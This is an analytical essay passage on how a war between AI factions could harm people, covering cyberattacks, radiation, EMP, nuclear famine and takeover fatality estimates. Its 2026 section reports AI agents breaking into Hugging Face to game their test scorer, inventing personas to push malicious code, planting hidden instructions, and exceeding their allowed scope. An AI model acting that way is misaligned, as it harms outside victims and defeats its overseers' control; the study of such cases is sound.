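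Saira Ghafur and colleagues (2019) later compared hospital records from that week with those from before and after. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day. The team found no increase in deaths, though they called deaths a crude measure of harm to patients.

In the third case, on 24 February 2022, an attack disabled modems on a satellite internet network about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The American company Viasat owned the network, and the Ukrainian army used it. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, so there was no blackout, but Enercon could not monitor or reset them remotely. Reconnecting most of them took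 until April. Viasat had to ship almost 30,000 replacement modems.

The attack on Viasat was far more precise than NotPetya, since it affected one company's network and did not spread. It still hit more customers outside Ukraine than inside.

### AI agents on the live internet in 2026

People chose where all these attacks started, but in 2026 AI agents began to attack outsiders that nobody had told them to attack. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

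Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their own test worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an oversight, and they were looking for a way to fool the scorer. They had already worked out the answers, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check.

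The agents were also surprisingly well organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that the others could learn from. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. This is the nearest thing so far to a group of AI agents acting as a faction, though its aim was a passing score. The investigators were studying the agents' behaviour, so their account is little help in judging how much the break-in harmed Hugging Face or its users. They also had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they described these tools as often unreliable.

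Later that month the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. It had given seven models internet access and set them to attack simulated networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

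In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project that anyone can propose changes to. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer in charge into accepting the change, but the volunteer refused. If the code had been accepted, it could have reached people whose only involvement was installing the software. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it, and only narrowly.

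The agents also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI tools to follow. One left messages inviting other agents to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Anyone who traced an attack to one of those accounts could easily have blamed the wrong agent.

The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use to downloads. According to OpenAI, the instructions did list the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits.

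AISI then tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release in September. This time language models simulated the whole exercise, including the internet, so no real systems were at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software or services they trust. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

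Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked others. The model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so 29.2 per cent is a poor guide to how often it would do this on the real internet. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's usual filters, which are meant to block such attacks.

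None of these agents was at war with another AI system, and those that found each other mostly cooperated. The incidents show that an agent can attack strangers simply because they are useful for its task. They are not evidence of how far the damage would spread if two capable factions tried to destroy each other's systems and kept retaliating.

### Whether defenders could contain the damage

AI could also protect people. A defender with access to a program's code can look for flaws before an attacker finds them, and one repair can protect every copy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is building a national system that uses AI to find and respond to attacks at "speed and scale", according to Futurescot. In a war between AI factions, such a system might protect the public from attacks by either side.

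The most advanced public test of AI attackers had no active defenders. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, which used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protection and no deliberate way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models started with more access to the network than AISI had intended.

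Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and 168 dollars to do so. Automatic protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders, and an alert team might notice one within 15 hours. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Another evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets but could find and exploit serious flaws in many others.

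Good defences may not reach everyone in time, however. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, David Moore and colleagues found. Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, and it had patched the flaw behind WannaCry two months before that attack. Many organisations wait weeks to install patches because they must first check that nothing else will break, and some old equipment no longer gets patches at all. Haigh now advises organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days".

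The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, some of which put services out of action. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that AI mainly made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale across essential national services, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

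Whether repair could keep up depends on how quickly attackers return. If they keep finding new flaws, each computer might work for *D* days on average before an attack disables it, and its owner might then need *R* days to restore it. The share of computers out of action at any time would be *R* / (*R* + *D*).

| Days working between attacks | Days to restore | Share out of action |
|---|---|---|
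| 365 | 10 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |

If AI makes both attackers and repairers ten times as fast, the share stays at 50 per cent. But AI cannot speed up all repairs equally. Software can be restored from a copy, while a ruined modem needs a replacement that someone has to make and deliver. If attacks speed up and deliveries do not, the result is closer to the last row.

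Defending against cyberattacks can also harm civilians. When Britain's Department for Work and Pensions detected an attack in November 2026, it took its benefits and pension websites offline as a precaution. According to LBC, some stayed down for more than 48 hours and the department brought in 600 extra people to answer telephones, though regular payments continued. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the attackers had used AI tools, but IBTimes UK cautioned that this was not a completed forensic finding. A single shutdown like this is easy to bear, but a war between AI factions might cause one every week.

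An automatic defender can also make mistakes on a huge scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although there had been no attack. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar AI systems as a risk, and a country that relied on one AI defender for all its hospitals would face that risk.

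Each faction's defenders would presumably protect the computers it needed. They might leave a small hospital's machines unprotected, or disable them if a rival had hijacked them. Defenders working for the public would have to protect those machines against attackers that might be more capable than they are.

Organisations with good security teams and plenty of spare equipment would probably survive a single attack with limited damage, as most victims have until now. Poorer ones would be much less likely to survive months of fighting. Even Maersk was lucky in 2017. NotPetya wiped almost every copy of the records that controlled access to its network, and the company recovered them from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken one copy offline before the attack. Maersk then had ten days to rebuild without another attack.

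## Weapons that harm humans and machines unequally

A blackout or a cyberattack harms people by disabling the machines they depend on, but other weapons kill people and leave machines working. Human armies have been wary of such weapons partly because they can harm the side that uses them, as when wind blew British chlorine back over British trenches at Loos in 1915. This risk would not apply to an AI faction's computers.

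| Weapon | Direct effect on people | Direct effect on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Illness and death, possibly worldwide | None |
| Chemical agent | Injury and death near the release | Little, though some agents corrode metal |
| Radiation | Death at a few grays | Ordinary electronics usually survive at least ten times as much |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Almost none | Damage to unprotected electronics over a wide area |
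| Nuclear blast and heat | Burns, crushing injuries, death | Destruction of buildings and the equipment in them |
| Nuclear soot | Famine, possibly worldwide | Less sunlight for solar panels |

Machines can stop when the people who run them fall ill. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. The virus damaged no equipment, but outbreaks in Malaysia in 2021 closed factories that package chips, and Ford and Toyota cut production for lack of parts. In 2020 New York's grid operator housed a few dozen control-room staff at work to keep them from catching the virus.

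An AI system working for the public might not be able to stop a more dangerous disease in time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) argues that even if friendly AI systems designed a vaccine quickly, people would still need months or years to test, manufacture and distribute it. An attacker could do further harm in the meantime.

Chemical agents act over a much smaller area. The gas that leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed thousands of people in the surrounding districts but left their houses standing.

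### Radiation

A gray is a radiation dose of one joule absorbed per kilogram of material. A whole-body dose of about 4 grays within a short time kills roughly half of people who get no treatment. Many ordinary chips tolerate roughly 50 to 200 grays, though some fail earlier, and chips hardened for spacecraft tolerate 1,000 or more.

| Dose (grays) | Person without treatment | Ordinary electronics | Hardened electronics |
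|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radiation sickness, usually survivable | Work normally | Work normally |
| 4 | About half die within two months | Usually work normally | Work normally |
| 10 | Almost all die within weeks | Mostly work, sensitive parts may drift | Work normally |
| 100 | Dies within a day or two | Many fail | Work normally |
| 1,000 | Dies very quickly | Almost all fail | Most still work |

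A faction could therefore keep ordinary machines running in places where people would die, and use hardened machines where ordinary ones would fail. The dose rate from radioactive fallout drops roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two days it is about a hundredth of what it was after one hour. Machines could return to a contaminated site well before people.

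These figures are for a dose that accumulates slowly. A sudden burst can scramble a circuit at a dose too small to cause lasting damage, and a robot's cameras and motors may fail before its chips do. At Chernobyl in 1986, several of the remote-controlled machines that Soviet engineers sent to clear radioactive debris from the roof broke down. More than 3,000 men then did the work by hand, most for a minute or two each.

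In the 1970s the United States planned a neutron weapon, which would have killed tank crews mainly through radiation. Critics attacked it as a bomb that killed people and spared property. This was an exaggeration, since the blast would still have wrecked nearby buildings. President Carter put off production in 1978.

An ordinary nuclear explosion damages machines as well as people. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the heat can burn people and start fires kilometres away, and the shock wave can pulverise buildings. The human body can survive pressures that would flatten a house, so most blast deaths come from collapsing buildings or flying debris.

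### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces little or no blast on the ground, but it can send an electromagnetic pulse across a large area. After an American test over the Pacific in July 1962, about 300 streetlights went out in Honolulu, some 1,400 kilometres away. The pulse does not injure people directly, but it would harm those who lost power, water and medical care as a result.

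Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, divides the electromagnetic pulse into three parts. E1 peaks within a few billionths of a second and can reach 50,000 volts per metre at the worst-hit point on the ground. Cables pick it up like antennas and carry the surge into connected equipment. E2 resembles a nearby lightning strike. E3 is much weaker and slower, at tens of volts per kilometre, and affects the grid like a severe solar storm. Horton, Schenkman and Greenwood explain that E3 drives currents through long power lines into transformers, which can then overheat, distort the supply and draw so much extra power that the voltage collapses.

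Horton worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that electricity companies support. EPRI studied the question for three years with 63 American utilities and published its final report in April 2019. It found that the first part of the pulse could damage or disrupt digital protective relays, which detect a fault and disconnect a line before the equipment burns out. It estimated that about 5 per cent of line terminals in a region might have an affected relay at 25,000 volts per metre, and about 15 per cent at 50,000.

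The EMP Commission, which the US Congress set up in 2001, had been much more pessimistic. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman asked its chairman, William Graham, about a novel in which nine in ten Americans die within a year of an EMP attack. Graham replied that this was about the right range, but that nobody had any experience of such a loss. The figure is a guess with no model behind it.

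| Question | EPRI | EMP Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Relays and other control electronics | Some damage, which utilities can reduce | Failures in many places at once |
| Large transformers | Widespread damage unlikely | Loss of many, with a year or more to replace them |
| Strength of the slow pulse to plan for | 35 volts per kilometre | 85 volts per kilometre |
| Length of the blackout | Regional, with recovery similar to past blackouts if utilities protect against the fast pulse | Months or years over much of the country |

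Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in pulse strength shown in the third row. A pulse more than twice as strong drives far larger currents through transformers. EPRI based its figure on a simulation from Los Alamos National Laboratory, while the commission used measurements from Soviet nuclear tests.

Solar storms are the best natural comparison for the slow pulse. One in March 1989 brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and cut power to some six million people, but the utility restored most of the supply within nine hours. This supports EPRI's view that a grid can collapse without losing many transformers. A solar storm has no fast pulse, however, so Quebec's engineers did not also have to replace damaged electronics.

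EPRI's report does not support the idea of a national blackout lasting many months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, which the US Air Force backed, praised the relay tests but rejected this conclusion. In OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), it warned that effective protection would never be built if the government relied on EPRI's methods. There is reason for some caution about EPRI's findings, because the utilities that supported its work would pay for much of that protection.

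The institute had also studied only the transmission system, the high-voltage network between power stations and towns. Horton admitted in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything". The institute's results are therefore of little use for predicting damage to power stations, water pumps, telephone exchanges or the computers in hospitals. EPRI makes a good case against the commission's worst fears for transformers, but nobody has shown that the rest of society would recover as quickly as the high-voltage lines.

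A single building is fairly simple to protect. Horton reports that a control house with metal on all six sides shielded its relays adequately. An AI faction could build its data centres the same way and generate its own power. A pulse would then do less damage to the faction than to the public, whose phones, pumps and shop tills would be unshielded. If only one of two factions had shielded its machines, it would gain by using a pulse against the other, and bystanders in the affected area would be harmed.

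### Famine after a nuclear war

Soot from burning cities can block sunlight around the world for years if it rises above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated how many people would starve as a result.

They used a climate model to simulate how soot from several hypothetical wars would change the weather, and how that weather would affect maize, rice, wheat, soybeans, grass and sea fish. They then calculated how much food each country would have, assuming that countries would stop trading food, people would eat all stored food in the first year, and half the grain normally fed to livestock would go to people. The last column below shows how many people would starve by the end of the second year if each country fed its remaining people 1,911 kilocalories a day.

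| Soot (million tonnes) | War | Weapons | Size of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
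| 150 | United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Famine kills between nine and eighteen times as many people as the explosions in these scenarios, and many of the victims live in countries that took no part. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the food available falls by less than a fifth in India and Pakistan, but by 79 per cent in the United States, 82 per cent in China and 89 per cent in Russia, where the cold does far more damage to crops. These percentages do not include the destruction of farms, roads and ports in the countries at war.

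The assumption about trade matters a lot in the smallest war. Xia and colleagues found that ending food trade would leave about 5 per cent of the world's people unfed even without any soot. That is roughly 350 million people at the 2010 population they used. The 255 million in the first row is lower because people eat some of the grain normally fed to livestock. In the largest war the soot matters far more, since harvests of the main crops fall by around 90 per cent.

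Countries could prevent many of the deaths by sharing food. If people ate all the grain now grown for livestock, wasted nothing at home and divided food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Xia and colleagues doubted that countries would share food so equally. They also left out new foods that grow without much light, which would reduce deaths, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would increase them.

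### How much soot would rise

Critics accept that soot high in the atmosphere would cool the Earth, but dispute how much would get there. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated the small war between India and Pakistan in the first row above, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, the cooling was similar to that in earlier studies. But when they simulated the fires themselves, these produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, nearly all of which stayed low enough for rain to remove.

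Robock and colleagues objected that Reisner's Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, ignored the heat that clouds release as they form, and stopped the simulation too soon. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner's team reported new simulations with different amounts of fuel. It defended its wind assumptions and the length of its simulation, but agreed that the heat from clouds needed more research. It also conceded that its simulated fire had never become a firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw air inwards. It thought firestorms unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because so many of their buildings are concrete.

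The climate effect of a regional nuclear war seems to depend on how much fuel burns. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found no effect on the global climate when 1 gram of fuel burned per square centimetre of city. At 16 grams, with a hundred fires as intense as the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and reduced sunlight for about four years. Earlier studies had found 8 to 15 years.

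The largest figure in the table is also open to question. Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) report in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* that most studies of a full-scale war assume 150 million tonnes of soot, though one 1990 study gave a range of 20 to 290 million. They simulated 12 to 24 million tonnes in a Canadian climate model. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed in the lower atmosphere and disappeared within a year. With 24 million tonnes, the world was still about 0.6°C cooler on average six to fifteen years after the war, and with 12 million the difference was under 0.2°C. The largest exchange the National Academies proposed for future modelling has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number Xia and colleagues assumed.

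Studies still disagree about how regional nuclear wars would affect the climate. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation in which the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year and the United States by about 4°C, with effects that last around six years. The National Academies made no estimate of their own and found that how the resulting fires would behave was among the greatest uncertainties.

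Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly predicted severe cooling, while their critics have mostly worked at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. He thinks the weapons laboratories' interests have shaped their conclusions. That is a reason to examine their assumptions closely, but Wagman's result shows that a low estimate can follow from a reasonable assumption about fuel. The deaths in the table are best read as those that would follow if that much soot rose high enough. A United Nations panel is due to report on the subject in 2027.

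Even if a nuclear attack destroyed an enemy who never fired back, the soot would ruin the attacker's own harvests. The university researchers conclude that a government should hesitate to strike first, out of concern for its own people. Ross calls this lesson *self-assured destruction*.

This restraint would be much weaker for an AI faction, which does not need food. Soot would harm its machines mainly by reducing their power supply. The science magazine Eos quotes the climate scientist Joshua Coupe as saying that sunlight at the surface falls by around 75 per cent in the first years of a nuclear winter, and average rainfall by about 58 per cent. A faction that used solar panels or hydroelectric dams would lose much of its electricity, while one that used nuclear reactors would lose little and would find its data centres easier to cool in the colder air.

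### When attacking a rival's people pays

Two factions that could each kill the other's people would be in a position like two nuclear powers. Bengio and colleagues note that peace is stable when each side knows an attack could lead to its own destruction, but not when one side can destroy the other with high certainty. Peace also becomes less stable when only one side has people to lose.

Suppose factions A and B each start with 100 units of wealth and power a year. Part of this depends on humans, such as workers, soldiers or allied governments, and a faction loses that part if they die. The rival gains half of what the victim loses, because it can take over some of the victim's markets, hardware or territory. Suppose also that a faction whose people are attacked always kills the other side's people in return.

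| A's reliance on people | B's reliance on people | B if it attacks nobody | B after it attacks and A replies | Does attacking pay for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 70 | No |
| 60 | 30 | 100 | 100 | No difference |
| 60 | 10 | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| 60 | 0 | 100 | 130 | Yes |
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | No difference |

In the first row, B gains 30 from A's loss but loses 60 when A retaliates, so both do better by sparing each other's people. In the fourth row, B still gains 30, while A ends with 40 and cannot deter the attack by threatening to do the same, because it has nobody to kill in return. Under these assumptions, B does better by attacking whenever A relies on people more than twice as heavily as B does.

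The same numbers apply to a weapon whose effects spread to everyone, such as a pathogen or soot, even if A never retaliates, because B's own people die from B's attack. That would deter a faction that relied heavily on people, but not one that didn't rely on them.

If neither faction needs people, as in the last row, B gains nothing by killing them, since their deaths do not weaken A. This gives people little protection. They could still die in an attack on machines, or because they were using land or electricity that a faction wanted, and neither faction would lose anything by their deaths. Mutual deterrence protects a third party only if one of the deterring sides values that party.

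Slight care for humans can change the result when the gain is small. If B estimates the human loss at 1,000 and weights it at 0.02, it counts the loss as 20, which cancels the gain in the third row but not the gain of 30 in the fourth.

A could also threaten B's machines. If A could reply by destroying half of B's 100 units, B would see the attack in the fourth row as worthwhile only if it thought the chance of that reply was below 60 per cent. A would need weapons that still worked after its people had died, so its threat would be weak if humans operated them.

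The assumption that the attacker gains half of the loss is arbitrary. If the attacker gained only a tenth, B would gain 6 from the attack in the fourth row, and a weight of 0.01 on human lives would be enough to stop it. An attacker would gain little from killing the workers if the chip plants were useless without them.

### Dependence on human labour

Most AI systems now rely on people for nearly everything physical, though their computers may be the part that needs people least. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a container on the seabed off Orkney and left them alone for two years. Six failed, compared with eight of 135 similar Microsoft servers on land. People still had to keep the container supplied with electricity from the shore.

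Replacing chips takes far more labour. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people and buys machines that only a few firms can build or service. A faction that killed a large part of humanity could keep its existing computers running for a time, but it would soon struggle to repair power lines and could not replace its hardware. Bengio and colleagues accept that an AI system that escaped human control would depend on human industry for energy and hardware until robots became as dexterous and common as people. Both factions would be in the first row of the table.

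They do not expect this dependence to last. An AI system that wanted to preserve itself would have a reason to stop relying on humans, since the people it depends on could also shut it down. They think a deal between humans and such a system would probably hold only until the system could take over.

Robot labour would have opposite effects depending on which faction had it. If B replaced its workers with robots, it would lose its reason to avoid a weapon that kills people everywhere. If A did so, B would no longer gain by killing A's workers. As with the power grid, people are in the greatest danger while only one faction can do without them. If both factions replaced their workers at the same speed, they would pass from the first row to the last without either gaining by an attack. B might also attack A's people before A finished building its robots, while this could still weaken A.

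A cautious faction might also keep some people alive as a reserve workforce in case its robots failed. Disease does not stop robots, but a software flaw could stop every robot of one design at once. This reserve would require far fewer than eight billion people.

### Humans with nuclear weapons

People can also protect themselves by threatening to retaliate. Nine countries had about 12,000 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025. As long as humans control them, a faction that set out to kill large numbers of people would risk losing its data centres, power stations and chip plants. This threat can work even against a faction that does not rely on human workers, because it endangers the machines.

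A government that retaliated against an AI faction with nuclear strikes on its computers might have to kill its own citizens or someone else's, because the computers may be in or near cities. Soot from the fires could then block sunlight and starve the survivors while the remaining machines kept running. The government would also have to know whom to strike. A missile launch is usually easy to trace, but the origin of a disease may stay in doubt for years, as it has with Covid-19. If two factions were fighting and people began to die of a disease, each could blame the other.

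A threat to retaliate is most credible from people who have already lost almost everything, but by then it can save few of them. A threat to destroy a faction's chip plants would be more credible early on, while the plants were few, far from cities and impossible to replace without human help.

Robot labour would weaken this threat too. A faction with robots could build spare sites in remote places and repair the damage after a strike without human crews. To do the same harm, people would have to keep a larger share of their weapons ready. They could also gradually lose control of the weapons if governments came to rely on AI systems and robots to maintain them, watch for attacks and pass on orders.

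## Why a race between AI systems makes sparing humans costly

A faction could kill people without weapons. Its power stations, factories and data centres would take up land, give off heat and pollute, and if it kept building them fast enough, people would have nowhere left to live. Holding back would save them but slow the faction down, a delay that would matter little if it had no rivals left.

### A winner with no rivals

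In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers misaligned AI systems that have seized effectively all power. He thinks that if they had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. He estimates that sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

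A month's delay matters so little because the winner stands to gain so much. The AI systems could eventually spread to other galaxies, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying some of these out of reach. Starting a month late therefore reduces what the winner can reach, but Greenblatt estimates the loss is probably well under a billionth of everything it could ever use.

That delay might secure people only a very poor life. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt describes a winner that builds at full speed until it can make shelters, pauses while it moves everyone into them, then continues. The oceans might boil outside. Leaving the Earth intact and expanding in space instead would mean a longer delay, probably less than a year and at most about three years.

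Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the winner would care at least slightly about humans. It might have picked this up in training, or others, such as aliens it expects to meet, might pay it to keep people alive. He gives a 20 per cent chance that slight care would not be enough. The winner might be too impatient to accept any delay, it might never get round to such a minor goal, or several AI systems might be in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, which he rounds to 70 per cent.

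He adjusts this slightly, mainly because the winner might care a good deal more than slightly, and then adds two other causes of death.

| Cause | Harm to people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| AI systems that want to kill people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
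| All causes | About 50% of people die on average | 25% |

The takeover figures apply only if industry has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt later became more pessimistic and told a reader that industrial expansion might have a 35 per cent chance of killing more than half of humanity and a 25 per cent chance of causing something like extinction.

These are Greenblatt's guesses, from notes he called low-effort. The 85 per cent is the most doubtful. One commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI system that slightly preferred a living Earth to a dead one might still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a billionth of one's resources, however large that turned out to be. He argued that most people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Nobody knows whether training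 would produce an AI system that resembled people in this respect.

He also did not say how much of his 20 per cent chance that slight care would fail comes from the danger of a race. That chance could be much higher if a race were already under way. If it were 60 per cent, for example, the chance that people would survive through slight care would fall from 68 to 34 per cent.

### Christiano and Soares

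The argument that rivalry between AI systems makes them less likely to spare humans appeared earlier, in the comments on a blog post. In that post, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, argued that an AI system with no concern for people would kill them. He wrote that it could burn plants and animals for energy, and that the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the sun with solar collectors. He added that it would have reason to fear that survivors might build a competing AI system.

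Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should have talked about quantities. He guessed that an AI system would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so even a tiny preference for keeping people alive would outweigh the gain. He still put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at around 50 per cent, mostly for other reasons.

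Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The systems would together gain almost nothing if they all expanded a few days sooner, but one that got a few days ahead of the others might end up with a much larger share of resources. A system at war might therefore build as fast as it could, or seize resources from people, even if it would have preferred to spare them. He also thought that weak AI systems might kill people to carry out threats or remove opponents, and that some systems might want things incompatible with human survival.

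Soares answered that he did not expect long fights over resources. He thought the disagreement came from different views of how hard it would be for one AI system to gain a decisive advantage. If that were easy, the leader would defeat its rivals before a few days' growth could matter much.

Neither gave evidence on that point in the exchange. Another commenter expected AI to go from being able to do all AI research to far exceeding human ability in less than six months, but still found it plausible that several groups would be competing at the end. He compared them to the colonial powers, which fought one another while conquering everyone else.

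If one side wins as quickly as Soares expects, it soon has no rivals and can spare people while giving up almost nothing. Soares takes little comfort from this, because he thinks making an AI system care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as making it fully share their values. People would do best if one side won as quickly as Soares expects and AI systems came to care about humans as easily as Christiano thinks they might.

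### What a lost month costs

Suppose factions A and B are equally strong and each doubles its strength every month. A stops building for a month to move people to safety, and B carries on. B is then twice as strong as A, and stays twice as strong while both keep doubling monthly.

How much A loses depends on the contest function, the formula that turns strength into a share of the prize. A common one gives A the share

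*A*^*r* / (*A*^*r* + *B*^*r*)

where *A* and *B* are the two strengths and *r* sets how much it matters to be stronger. If *r* is 1, the shares are proportional to strength. If *r* is 4, a side with a modest lead takes nearly everything. With B twice as strong, A gets 1 / (1 + 2^*r*), which is 33, 20 or 6 per cent when *r* is 1, 2 or 4. It would have had 50 per cent if it had not stopped.

Even in the mildest of these cases, A gives up 17 per cent of the prize, more than a hundred million times the one-billionth that a lone winner would lose through the same delay.

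How much losing a month reduces A's share depends heavily on how fast the factions are growing. This table gives A's share after the lost month at four growth rates.

| Time for strength to double | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 49% | 49% | 47% |
| 1 year | 49% | 47% | 44% |
| 1 month | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| 10 days | 11% | 1.5% | 0.02% |

The slower speeds have better evidence. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to estimate how fast the economy could grow if robots and computers did all the work and most of the output went into building more of them. With the production methods of 2017, it could double about once a year. *The industrial explosion* gives a similar speed for robot factories that use today's technology. Growth would be slower at first. Binder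 expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Monthly doubling is much more speculative. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4: cheap power*, Binder designed a solar power system with thin panels that would last only about a year. Counting the factories that make it, he found that its energy needs would allow it to double in ten days to a month. The design would need abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. He also warned that chips and robots, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

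A month's delay would therefore set a faction back only slightly in the early years of a race. Christiano's delay of a few days would matter only later, if growth became very fast. At monthly doubling, a three-day delay cuts A's share from 50 per cent to 48, 47 or 43 per cent for the three values of *r*.

Nobody knows the right value of *r* either. It would be high if the stronger side could wipe out the weaker one, and closer to 1 if the two sides divided territory roughly according to their strength.

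### Why both factions might refuse to wait

If A and B both waited a month to spare humans, each would still have half of the prize, and they would lose only the tiny amount that a lone winner loses by waiting. Either one would lose much more by waiting alone.

Caring slightly about people might not be enough to bring this about. Suppose people survive only if both factions wait. As in earlier examples, the prize is worth 100 and each faction counts the human loss as 20. The table shows what A ends up with.

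| Who waits | A's result if *r* = 1 | A's result if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Only B | 47 | 60 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| Only A | 13 | 0 |

If *r* is 2, A does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both race and get 30 each when they could have had 50 each.

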